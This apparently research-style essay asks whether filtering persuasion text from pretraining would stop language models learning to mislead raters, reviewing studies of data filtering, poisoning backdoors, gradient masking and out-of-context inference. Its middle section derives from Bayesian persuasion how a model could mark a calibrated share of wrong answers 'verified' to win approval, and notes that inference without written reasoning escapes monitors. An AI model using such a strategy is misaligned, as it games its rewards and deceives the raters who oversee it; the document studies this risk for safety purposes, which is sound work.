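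A narrow filter might be less effective. EleutherAI's filter removed more than 8% of all documents and brought scores down to about chance, while Wei reports that removing only the most specific text did little. Casper and colleagues add that filters for niche scientific topics have not produced durable safeguards either. They think success may depend on the details of the filter, which developers' model cards often omit. The comparison is imprecise because the teams used different models and different versions of the questions, and Chen and colleagues may have removed more text than the word "narrow" suggests.

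It is much harder to tell whether models inferred the missing knowledge. The near-chance scores in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't infer much of it, at least not while answering factual questions. A frontier model might infer more, but if it answered correctly without tools, it could have either worked out the answer or learned it from a page that the filter missed. To tell which, researchers would need to test filtered and unfiltered models of several sizes without tools, and carefully search the remaining text for each answer. None of the developers has published anything like this.

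Finally, Anthropic may have been asking for more than a filter could provide. A company that wants to rule out serious help with a weapon needs a model that fails at some essential step almost every time, even with a search engine. A filter could remove a third of the relevant knowledge, as Chen and colleagues' did, and still fall far short of that standard. Their positive result and Wei's negative one are therefore compatible, and could even come from equally effective filters.

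Opus 4's test results fit several of these explanations. It did much better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on long virology tasks but slightly worse on 33 questions about biological weapons, beating experts on 17 where Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18. This is roughly the pattern to expect if a filter had limited the model's knowledge while its skill with tools improved. However, a difference of one question means very little, and Anthropic considers that test's scoring unreliable.

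### How broad a persuasion filter would have to be

Biological weapons are fairly easy to filter. EleutherAI removed documents that contained at least two specialist terms from a list, and this filter was broad enough to work without doing much harm elsewhere. A similar list could not work for persuasion, because people mostly use common words to flatter and mislead each other.

If Wei is right that removing only the most specific text does little, filtering out only persuasion manuals would probably do little too, especially since the remaining text would still be full of examples of persuasion. A filter broad enough to also remove those examples would probably harm the model's other capabilities far more than Anthropic was willing to accept in biology.

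The two repairs that the *Deep Ignorance* researcher suggested don't transfer well to persuasion either. Extra text on general biology can replace text on dangerous biology because the two contain different facts. The obvious replacement for manipulative writing is honest argument, but a model trained on more of it would still learn to sound convincing. Offering registered users a second, unfiltered model makes sense for a subject that few people need, but almost everyone who uses a chatbot wants help at some point with a complaint, an application or a difficult message.

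EleutherAI got a discouraging result when it tested filtering for tendencies instead of knowledge. Another group's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. EleutherAI also expects finding good data to be the main obstacle to retraining a filtered model, since the fine-tuning took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, but persuasive writing is not hard to find.

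Persuasion filtering doesn't have to work as well as weapons filtering to be useful. A weapons filter has to make a model almost useless to a determined attacker, while a persuasion filter would help if hurried raters approved fewer wrong answers. A reduction of a third, too small to satisfy Anthropic, would be well worth having for persuasion. Wei also allowed that the balance could be different for risks other than weapons, and didn't rule out filtering text that has little legitimate use. That might include papers on how to evade an AI system's monitors and a few manuals on manipulation, but most persuasive text has plenty of legitimate uses.

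## Persuasion text that slips past the filter, and how larger models learn from it

Any persuasion filter would miss some persuasion text, which could matter more as models grow. Developers train larger models on more text, so more persuasion would get past the filter, and larger models can learn from rarer examples. In a translation experiment, a larger model kept most of an ability that a smaller one lost when researchers removed the relevant text. The medical experiments had the opposite result, even though their filters also missed some of the text they targeted.

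### How much text a filter would leave behind

Suppose a developer trains on 20 tokens for every parameter, a common rule of thumb. Suppose also that 0.5% of the corpus is persuasion text and that the filter has 95% recall. These last two figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. For a model with N parameters, the residual text in tokens is

20 × N × 0.005 × 0.05 = N / 200.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Persuasion text before filtering | Residual text |
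| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 100 million | 5 million |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1 billion | 50 million |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10 billion | 500 million |

If a book is about 100,000 tokens long, the smallest model would train on the equivalent of 50 books of persuasion, and the largest on 5,000. To leave the largest model with only 50 books, the filter would need a recall of 99.95%. Many developers also train on more text than this rule suggests. EleutherAI trained its 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 80 tokens per parameter, which would leave four times as much residual text as the rule implies.

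The persuasion text that slips past the filter is 0.025% of the corpus at every size, so its growth matters only if its effect depends on the amount as well as the share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found a case where the amount was what mattered. In that study, 250 planted documents could make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This is only an analogy for persuasion, because every planted document was written to teach the same fixed response to the same phrase, while persuasion text teaches many loosely related skills.

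The arithmetic also treats the text the filter misses as a random sample of all persuasion text, which it probably wouldn't be. A classifier is most likely to miss persuasion that looks like ordinary helpful writing, which is the kind most useful for fooling a rater.

### How rare a lesson can be

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied how common a fact has to be before a model learns it. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace or employer. For a given mixture, small models recalled almost nothing, but above a certain size accuracy jumped to over 60%. Longer training barely helped models below that size. One with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

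Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited room. A model reduces its overall loss most by storing whatever helps it predict the most text. If its loss on ordinary web text falls with its capacity M as M^−α, the gain from giving web text a little more room falls as M^−(α+1). A fact is worth storing once it is common enough to beat that gain, so the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

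f ∝ M^−(α+1).

The researchers estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, so they expected an exponent of 1.283. They measured 1.152 on the biographies. They found a similar pattern in three families of released models (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2), using Wikipedia page views as a rough stand-in for how often facts appear in training data. Larger models had learned facts about less popular subjects, though the slope differed between families.

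The measured exponent can be used to estimate how much larger a model would have to be to learn a fact despite filtering. A filter that removes 95% of the mentions of a fact (95% recall) makes it 20 times rarer, so a model would need about 13 times as many parameters to learn it, since 13^1.152 is roughly 20. The figure would be about 4 times at 80% recall and 55 times at 99%. Invented biographies are very different from sales patter, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show that higher recall can delay the learning of a fact without preventing it.

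For a single fact, the benefit of filtering would therefore rise and then fall as models grow. Suppose a model needs 1 billion parameters to learn a particular sales technique from unfiltered data, and 13 billion to learn it from filtered data. Below 1 billion, neither model learns it, so the filter makes no difference. Between 1 and 13 billion, only the unfiltered model learns it. Above 13 billion, both do, so the filter no longer helps.

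Persuasion is more of a skill than a set of facts, and Gu and colleagues also tested how models learn a skill. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced the documents that mentioned "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line. Models again went from failing to succeeding quite suddenly as model size or the frequency of the examples increased. Calculating a slope is a very simple skill, though, and the researchers expect the jumps to be harder to see in varied real text, where some things are easier to learn than others.

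### Translation after researchers removed the translations

The closest published case of a shrinking effect comes from machine translation. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) investigated how PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, had learned to translate without being deliberately trained on translations. They found over 30 million pairs of translated sentences across 44 languages in its training data, in sources such as web pages and books.

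They then trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, without any of the examples in which they had detected a translation. Those examples made up 0.5% of the data, the same share as the persuasion text in the arithmetic above, and the researchers replaced them with other bilingual text. In a stricter version, they trained only on text that their tools had identified as English.

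The table shows the models' BLEU scores for translating into English without any examples in the prompt. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The four high-resource languages (those with the most training text) were French, German, Spanish and Italian.

| Languages | Model size | Nothing removed | Translations removed | All detected non-English text removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
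| High-resource | 1 billion | 12.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| High-resource | 8 billion | 24.0 | 22.2 | 17.3 |
| Medium-resource | 1 billion | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Medium-resource | 8 billion | 13.0 | 10.2 | 4.7 |
| Low-resource | 1 billion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Low-resource | 8 billion | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

For the high-resource languages, removing translations lowered the small model's score by 7.4 points and the larger model's by only 1.8. With five example translations in the prompt, the losses were 5.9 and 3.0 points. The larger model could evidently manage with weaker evidence, such as French and English texts that were not translations of each other.

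The effect did not shrink everywhere. Averaged over all 44 languages, removing translations lowered both models' scores by 1.3 points without examples. With five examples, it lowered the larger model's score slightly more (1.9 points against 1.7). The small model could hardly translate most of these languages even with the translations included, so its scores had little room to fall. As a share of the original score, the average loss without examples fell sharply, from about 60% for the small model to 18% for the larger one. Whether the benefit of a filter shrinks can therefore depend on whether one measures it in points or percentages, and on how good the unfiltered model was.

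Briakou and colleagues also warn that their 8-billion-parameter models were probably under-trained. They gave both sizes the same amount of text, about 105 tokens per parameter for the small model and 13 for the larger one. Further training could have narrowed or widened the gap. Because the amount of text stayed the same, so did the amount that the tools missed. In normal development, both would grow with the model. The experiment tested only two sizes, both small by current standards, so its result is an early warning but does not establish a trend.

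The harsher filter removed all text identified as another language. After that, the small model kept 9% of its score on the high-resource languages, while the larger one kept 72%. Briakou and colleagues found this ability only in languages written in the Latin alphabet. They suggest that larger models make better use of the foreign text their tools missed, and of similarities between those languages and English. On the medium-resource languages, most of which use other scripts, the gap between the full and English-only models grew from 2.7 points at the small size to 8.3 at the larger one. So as model size increased, the same filter had less effect on languages that resembled the remaining text and more effect on a group that mostly didn't.

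Radford, Wu and colleagues deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data for GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it still learned some French (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes of text. That is 0.025%, by coincidence the same share as the residual text in the persuasion example. Some of it consisted of French phrases quoted in English articles, often with a translation beside them.

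Given a few example translations in its prompt, GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU from French into English. This beat several earlier systems designed to learn translation without paired sentences, though the best of them scored 33.5. From English into French it scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual dictionary. Radford and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's strong English. A little French was enough to work out roughly what a sentence meant, and the model could already write good English. A model trained with persuasion text filtered out would have a similar advantage, because it could still write fluently and explain things clearly.

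Training data for models other than GPT-2 also contained leftover foreign text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that supposedly English corpora can contain hundreds of millions of foreign tokens even when less than 1% of the text is foreign, which is within the error rate of good language classifiers. Models did better in languages with more leftover text. Manipulation is much harder to detect than French, so a persuasion filter would probably miss a larger share of its target.

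### What classifier errors do to a filter

Rathi and Radford tested how much errors matter in their medical experiments by adding more of them. Their best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped some of its decisions at random, so that medical tokens stayed in the training data and other tokens came out. If a classifier has accuracy a and the researchers flip a fraction r of its decisions, the new error rate is

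1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

Flipping 10% of the decisions therefore raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The researchers trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each error rate. The compute slowdown fell roughly as a power of the error rate, so the first few extra errors reduced it the most. A filter thus loses much of its advantage when its classifier goes from very good to fairly good.

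Random flips are also less damaging than real mistakes in one respect, because they let through a little of every kind of persuasion text, while a real classifier may keep missing the same kind. If a classifier always missed reassuring but unsupported claims, for instance, a model could learn that technique almost as well as it would without filtering.

A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold, so that it removes anything even slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford tried this when filtering medical text from the training data of models with up to 521 million parameters. They found that stricter filters gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, provided the models were large enough. They reason that a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the rest, and a large model can learn the other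 subjects from what is left. The strict filters still made the models worse at everything. Rathi and Radford also used their best classifier for this test, so it is weaker evidence that a poor classifier would be good enough.

If larger models need less text to learn the subjects that are kept, they also need less to learn the one that is filtered out. A strict threshold therefore helps only if it removes a much larger proportion of the target text than of everything else. A strict filter for medical text does this, but one for persuasion would remove some fiction and argument and still miss some flattery.

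The amount of text lost might be tolerable, though which text is lost is still the bigger worry. In the example above, reaching 99.95% recall for the 100-billion-parameter model would mean removing almost all 10 billion tokens of persuasion. If only 5% of what the filter removed were really persuasion, it would remove 200 billion tokens, a tenth of the corpus. *Beyond Data Filtering* notes that one of EleutherAI's hazardous-biology classifiers reached 98% recall at 44% precision, so 5% is a pessimistic guess, but precision usually falls most steeply over the last couple of percentage points of recall.

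Persuasion labels would probably be unreliable, and Rathi and Radford's results on weak labels are discouraging for filters that remove whole documents. They trained a small classifier and used its decisions as labels to train a larger one. The larger classifier was more accurate than the small one when both judged individual tokens, but consistently worse when both judged whole documents. Labels for whole sentences or documents worked nearly as well as token labels for training a token classifier, so a developer with only rough labels might still be able to build a token-level filter. That assumes the manipulative part of a text lies in particular words, which is often untrue.

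### Keeping missed text in a removable part of the model

A developer could try to control where a model stores what it learns from documents that get past the filter, rather than trying to catch every one. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes doing this with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for the target domain. Text that a classifier confidently labels as target-domain can change only that part. When the model trains on text confidently labelled as harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text without a confident label can change any part of the network. After training, the developer sets the weights in the reserved part to zero.

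The researchers tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Ordinary filtering quickly got worse when they let even a little Spanish through, but gradient masking was affected much less. For a model with 64 million parameters, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, the missed text had less than 1% of the lasting effect it would have had with ordinary filtering.

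The method seems to work because it reinforces itself. Once the reserved part has learned some Spanish from the labelled stories, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes that part too, because the model already handles Spanish there. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, whereas the fear about residual text is that larger models will learn more from it. If the 1% figure held for persuasion in a much larger model, 500 million missed tokens would have the effect of fewer than 5 million.

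There is little reason yet to expect the method to work on persuasion text in larger models. The researchers tested it on Spanish and biology, using tiny models. Spanish has its own words, so a network can easily separate it from English, and biology also has its own vocabulary. In the biology test, on English Wikipedia with a 254-million-parameter model, the method removed more biology than filtering did for the same performance on other subjects, but used about 5% more compute. The researchers measured only loss, and they expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, as with filtering.

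The method might fail differently on persuasion text. In the Spanish experiment, every missed story went into the uncertain group, so the reserved part could still learn from it. If a classifier confidently labelled a manipulative text as harmless because it looked friendly, the reserved part would be off, and the rest of the network would learn from the text directly. Even with correct labels, the habits a model uses to reassure a reader might be hard to separate from those it uses to explain.

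### When better filtering and better learning can go together

Larger models can learn from less text, but this does not contradict Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works better on larger models. Their largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as their smallest, and they increased the training text by roughly the same factor, so the amount of medical text that got past the filter must also have grown about thirtyfold. The slowdown from filtering still grew, so up to 1.8 billion parameters, the extra medical text was not enough for the filtered models to catch up with unfiltered ones.

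Gu and colleagues' account of competition for a model's capacity fits Roland and colleagues' suggestion that larger models depend more on specialized text to keep improving. As filtered models grow, they can learn common medical facts from text the filter missed, but unfiltered models of the same size are learning rarer ones. Unfiltered models will stay ahead only if the filter catches nearly all mentions of each fact and the retained text does not teach the same facts in another form. Specialist medicine meets both conditions fairly well.

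The results for translation fit this account too. French shares an alphabet with English and is similar enough to it that a model can learn a lot from a few fragments of text, so the loss shrank. The 8-billion-parameter model had less to learn from in most of the medium-resource languages, and the loss grew.

Persuasion probably does not meet the recall condition. A developer could report 95% recall and still miss far more than 5% of the persuasion text, because recall is measured only on text that somebody recognized and labelled as persuasion. This makes little difference for medicine, since a competent labeller rarely overlooks a paragraph about insulin. With persuasion, the classifier may miss the same text that the labeller missed, and the test would not count those misses.

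Persuasion probably meets the other condition less well, because so much ordinary text teaches the simple lessons that win over hurried raters. These lessons are few and very common, so as unfiltered models get larger, they would soon learn them all, and filtered models could then catch up. A filter could plausibly hold models back for longer on rarer material, such as fraudsters' detailed scripts.

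## Inferring manipulation strategies from general knowledge of people and incentives

Even if a filter removed every document about persuasion, the training data would still contain a lot of text about people. A capable model with the goal of winning approval might work out from that text how to mislead a rater. At least one effective strategy can be derived with a few lines of algebra, and language models can sometimes infer facts that no training document states. But the experiments showing such inference used simple, artificial tasks, and models often failed at the harder ones.

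### What a perfect filter would leave behind

Even a perfect persuasion filter would keep a textbook chapter on attention or a report of a trial, because neither is about manipulation. A model could still learn from them what people notice and believe.

A model could arguably learn to manipulate people from ordinary text. It can learn how people form judgments from writing about psychology, and how they react to different kinds of answers from dialogue. Training on ratings then rewards it for writing answers that people approve of. For questions the model can't answer, an obvious strategy would be to make the wrong answer resemble those that people accept without checking.

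If models can infer manipulation strategies from general knowledge of people and incentives, filtering would at best delay them from finding the simpler strategies, and larger models might find those sooner. Today's large models learned from unfiltered text, so measuring how persuasive they are can't show whether models can make these inferences.

### A strategy that follows from Bayes' rule

Economists have worked out one such strategy exactly. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show that one person can sometimes steer another who reasons perfectly and knows what the first is doing. In their main example, a prosecutor decides what investigation to carry out and must report the full result to a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor wins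 a conviction in 60% of cases.

The same numbers work for a rater. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are correct and that the rater knows this. The rater approves an answer if it has at least a 50% chance of being correct. The model can mark an answer as "verified", and it marks every correct answer and a share x of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a marked answer is correct is

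0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

This is at least 0.5 when x is at most 3/7. At exactly 3/7, the model marks 60% of its answers, and the rater approves all the marked answers even though half of them are wrong. The table compares this with other ways of marking 100 answers, 30 of them correct.

| Answers marked "verified" | Chance that a marked answer is correct | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Rater's correct verdicts |
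| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The 30 correct ones | 100% | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The 30 correct and 30 wrong ones | 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| The 30 correct and 40 wrong ones | 43% | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| All 100 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 70 |

In the third row, the rater makes no reasoning error and knows that a marked answer has a 50% chance of being correct. But the marks don't help the rater, who would be right just as often by rejecting every answer. Honest marks would have made every verdict correct but halved the model's approvals.

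Kamenica and Gentzkow explain why the best strategy has this form. The model marks every correct answer, because leaving one unmarked would lose an approval. It also marks as many wrong answers as it can while keeping the rater just confident enough to approve the marked ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an undecided receiver does what the sender wants, but this assumption barely affects the result. If the model marked 29 wrong answers instead of 30, the rater would clearly prefer to approve the marked answers, and the model would lose only one approval.

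More generally, if a share p of answers are correct and the rater's threshold t is higher than p, the model can win approval for at most p/t of its answers. To do so, it marks this share of the wrong ones:

x = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)).

If the rater is demanding and sets a threshold of 90%, the model could get only one in 21 of its wrong answers approved. A more accurate model could get a larger share approved. If p rises from 30% to 45% and the threshold stays at 50%, the share of wrong answers that the model can get approved rises from 43% to 82%. Being right more often could therefore be enough to let a larger model exploit raters more, unless the raters became stricter. Removing persuasion text would not prevent this.

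A filter would probably catch a paper called *Bayesian Persuasion*, but the idea is harder to remove. The paper's examples of senders include schools that give students coarse grades, agencies that score hospitals and software companies that offer limited trial versions. A school that gives strong and middling students the same grade does roughly what the model does with its marks. Any developer would also want to keep textbooks on probability and economics, which contain all the mathematics needed.

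### What the derivation leaves out

The theory assumes the model knows the rater's beliefs and threshold, and a mistake about either can lose it every approval. This happens in the fourth row of the table, where the model marks ten too many wrong answers. It would also happen if the model marked 3/7 of its wrong answers for a rater who thought only 25% of answers were correct, because that rater would give a marked answer a 44% chance of being correct. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, although the judge does. It looks for investigations that work well whatever the true figure is. A model in the same position could choose a cautious strategy, such as marking fewer wrong answers.

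The model also has to be able to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. If it can't, the answers it marks will be no more likely to be correct than the others.

A bigger difficulty is that Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the receiver knows how the sender designed the signal, and that the sender can't distort or conceal the result. This is reasonable for drug trials, which researchers have to register in advance, but it fits a chatbot badly. A model could mark every answer, and a rational rater who realized this would ignore the marks. A rater could learn how reliable the marks were by later finding out which answers were wrong, but would otherwise have to take them on trust.

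Real people may trust claims like "verified" too much. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would gain the sender more in the same situation, but only if the receiver is rational. A rater who took "verified" at face value might approve all 100 answers. To take advantage of this, a model would need to know that people tend to believe such claims, which doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

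Raters may also have other quirks, such as a liking for long or confident answers. A rational rater would ignore length unless longer answers were more often correct, so a model would have to read about whether actual raters prefer longer answers, and by how much, or learn this later from their ratings. Perfect filtering could therefore leave a model with the general strategy but without the details that make it work on particular people.

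### Inferring facts that no document states

Although the algebra is easy, a language model might not do it unprompted or connect it with raters. The closest evidence comes from research on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers something from facts spread across its training documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) begins with the same worry about filtering, that a model could use the remaining hints to recover a dangerous fact a developer had censored.

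In their best-known experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of how far "City 50337" was from various known cities. The city was Paris, but no training document said so. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that the model couldn't just name a near neighbor, and the researchers added noise to the distances. They used five such unnamed cities, with about 5,000 statements for each. When asked which city the number stood for, the trained models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. For example, when offered typical foods from the city's country and its neighbors, they gave the correct one a probability of 57%.

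The models did this without writing any reasoning. The researchers also put up to 200 of the training statements in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, again without written reasoning, and it essentially failed. This suggests that the fine-tuned models worked out the cities during training rather than when asked. Rathi and Radford hoped that a monitor could catch a model reconstructing a filtered subject in its written reasoning, but a monitor would have had no written reasoning to check in this experiment.

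The other four tasks had mixed results:

- **Biased coins.** Models saw single coin flips and had to infer how biased each coin was. Their answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they gave were enough to tell whether a model had trained on a coin with a 70% or an 80% chance of heads in 22 of 24 cases. Telling those two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined many documents.
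- **Functions.** From pairs of inputs and outputs, models could write definitions of simple functions such as x + 14 and compute their inverses. They struggled with more complicated ones.
- **Mixtures of functions.** Each example came from one of two functions, and nothing in the text gave either a name. Models identified the pair more often than the baseline did, but still performed poorly.
- **Parity.** Models saw whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even, and had to infer the hidden values. They gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

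Treutlein and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4 on every task except functions, which would have cost too much. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four, even though the researchers had chosen the training settings using GPT-3.5 alone. On three of them, it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage was in drawing conclusions from what it had learned. But the two models could differ in design and fine-tuning method as well as size, and the researchers say that only more careful experiments could establish an effect of scale.

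They thought models of the time probably couldn't make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Far more capable models have replaced both of these, so the failures are weak evidence about what current models can't do.

The training data made inference unusually easy because it contained thousands of similar statements about a few unknowns. In pretraining, the hints about how to win over a rater would be scattered among billions of irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues expect this to make inference harder, though they say more varied data could help.

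The models also already knew about Paris and only had to recognize that an unfamiliar label referred to it. After perfect filtering, a model would have no existing concept of, say, the foot-in-the-door technique to recognize. It would still know about favors, requests and people's wish to seem consistent, and the technique is a fairly simple combination of these. The function experiments suggest that combining concepts is harder than recognizing them. Models could define many functions individually, but they beat the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one function to the result of another.

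### Recognizing a behavior from its description

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested a different kind of inference called abduction, which means finding the most likely explanation for something, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. The researchers invented three chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no examples of how it talks.

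They then gave each model a conversation in which its own replies seemed to follow one of these patterns, and asked the model what its name was and how it behaved. After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o identified itself as Pangolin at least 84% of the time. With no earlier replies, it did so 49% of the time, so the German accounted for only part of the result. GPT-4o did not reliably name the other two chatbots, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of vowels. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of inferring any of the names.

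In the second experiment, which has more to do with ratings, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven steps, each using replies with a higher proportion of words beginning with vowels than the last. The version already trained on the descriptions of the chatbots reached about 50% after four steps, while an ordinary GPT-4o took all seven. With GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

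This modestly supports persuasion filtering. The larger model learned a behavior faster after reading about it, and a filter would remove descriptions of manipulation. But the ordinary GPT-4o reached the same level three steps later, so the lack of descriptions only slowed it down. The researchers also used examples they had selected in advance, not reinforcement learning. Imran and colleagues leave open whether descriptions of flawed reward systems would make it easier for a model to exploit one.

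Imran and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's larger number of parameters explains the difference between the two models, but this is not clear. They cite earlier studies of a simpler task, in which models apply a fact stated in their training data. Accuracy on that task rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, but models struggled when they had to combine several facts. Working out how to fool a rater requires combining at least two facts, such as what the rater can't check and what the rater will believe without checking.

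In both the GPT-4 and GPT-4o experiments, the more capable model inferred more. If the same pattern held in filtered models, filtering would tend to help less as model size increased. However, each experiment compared only two commercial models, and neither tested the effect of removing data from pretraining.

### Which documents larger models draw on

Research on influence functions suggests that as models grow, the documents they learn an ability from may get harder to recognize. An influence function estimates how a model's output would have changed if a training document had counted for slightly more or less. Researchers can use it to find the documents that influenced an answer without retraining the model to test each one.

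Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the most striking trend was that larger models generalized more abstractly. The software company TruEra writes in its own summary that the smaller models drew on documents that shared keywords with the problem, even if their meaning was unrelated, while the larger ones drew on documents that contained similar reasoning.

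As an invented example, suppose a model claims to have checked every scene of a story when it hasn't. In a small model, the documents that most influence this claim might be ones that contain phrases like "I have checked". In a large one, they might include a story about a builder who tells a client that the foundations are sound. A filter that looks for the words or topics of persuasion could therefore remove most of what the small model learns from but miss much of what the large one learns from. Tests on small models would then overstate how well the filter works on large ones.

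This need not conflict with the medical experiments, in which filtering set larger models back further than smaller ones. A model can learn how a reassuring lie works from a story about a builder, but it can't learn the correct dose of a drug that way.

The influence results concern pretrained models, so they can indicate where a possible response came from but not why a finished chatbot prefers it. Grosse and colleagues also studied chatbot responses from a model larger than any of their four, but the patterns changed so much with size that they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to that larger model. Influence scores are only estimates, which may be why filtering by influence achieved so little in the Alignment Forum experiment described earlier.

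### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have trained language models entirely on text from before a certain year. This is a very broad filter, since it removes everything people learned or invented afterwards. If larger models can work out missing knowledge, they should gradually recover some of it.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether models like it could learn to program in Python, which appeared some sixty years later. They showed a series of these models a few Python functions and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than similar ones trained on web pages, but they improved slowly and steadily with more training compute.

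Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example in the prompt. One prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions, but say the ability would have to improve a lot before it is notable. The examples in the prompt also helped the model, which would otherwise have had to invent the language.

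A harder test would be whether such a model could come up with a later discovery. Levine and colleagues mention the helicopter, photocopying and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation as possible targets, but give no results. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, as one would expect of a model that wasn't trained on text about them. We can learn little about inference from this, because nobody could deduce most historical events from earlier ones.

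Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise in surprise with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text up to 1913. When they asked the model to explain and date events, its most accurate version got 6.2% of events before the cutoff right and 0.1% of those after it. The researchers treated any correct answer about a later event as a sign that the training data contained modern text. They traced two of these answers, on the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of publications that the library had dated by the year the series began. The study was designed to detect such leaks, so it can't show whether the model inferred any later events from earlier text.

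Leaks are a problem for this approach. The 1930 model's developers filtered its training text for anachronisms, but it still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaks in a persuasion filter would be even harder to find, because developers can't identify persuasion by checking dates.

Weak results from these models may also reflect their general limitations. Levine and colleagues found that errors in scanned text greatly slow learning. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on period writing. Of these, the 1930 model was the best at assigning high probabilities to authentic answers, but it did much worse when it had to write answers itself, and fell far behind recent commercial models. A stronger model with the same gap in its knowledge might infer more.

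All of these models were trained on some persuasion text. The training data for the 1930 model included books, newspapers and legal cases, and its developers later fine-tuned it on etiquette and letter-writing manuals, which are largely about making a good impression. A model trained on nothing written since 1930 would therefore still see plenty of advice on how to please people.

### Being able to derive a strategy and actually using it

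A model that can work out a manipulation strategy when asked won't necessarily use it in an ordinary answer. Someone who has studied probability may be able to solve the "verified" puzzle in ten minutes but never think of the solution while talking to a customer.

Underwood and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, could often recognize a better answer than the one they had written. They asked models to write passages in the style of a particular time and place, then showed each model its own weak attempts beside authentic passages and asked it to choose. The reasoning models picked the authentic text 71% to 84% of the time. Similarly, a filtered model might be able to tell which of two answers would fool a hurried rater, but not think of writing that answer itself.

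This gap means filtering could help even if manipulation is easy to derive, because a filtered model might rarely produce a false assurance for raters to reward. The protection would be weakest against the simplest tricks, since a model could write "I have checked this" by accident. It would be stronger against a strategy like the one in the table, which requires carefully balancing honest and dishonest marks over many answers. However, training on ratings could find that balance by trial and error, even if the model doesn't understand it.

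To infer manipulation strategies, a model also needs the objective of persuading someone, which pretraining doesn't provide. A model trained only to predict text might continue a conversation with flattery because the speaker seems like a flatterer, but its training doesn't reward it for winning a rater's approval or working out what would persuade the person reading. That objective appears when developers begin training on ratings, or when a user asks for an answer that will convince someone.

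## What makes large models persuasive, and how much of it a filter could remove

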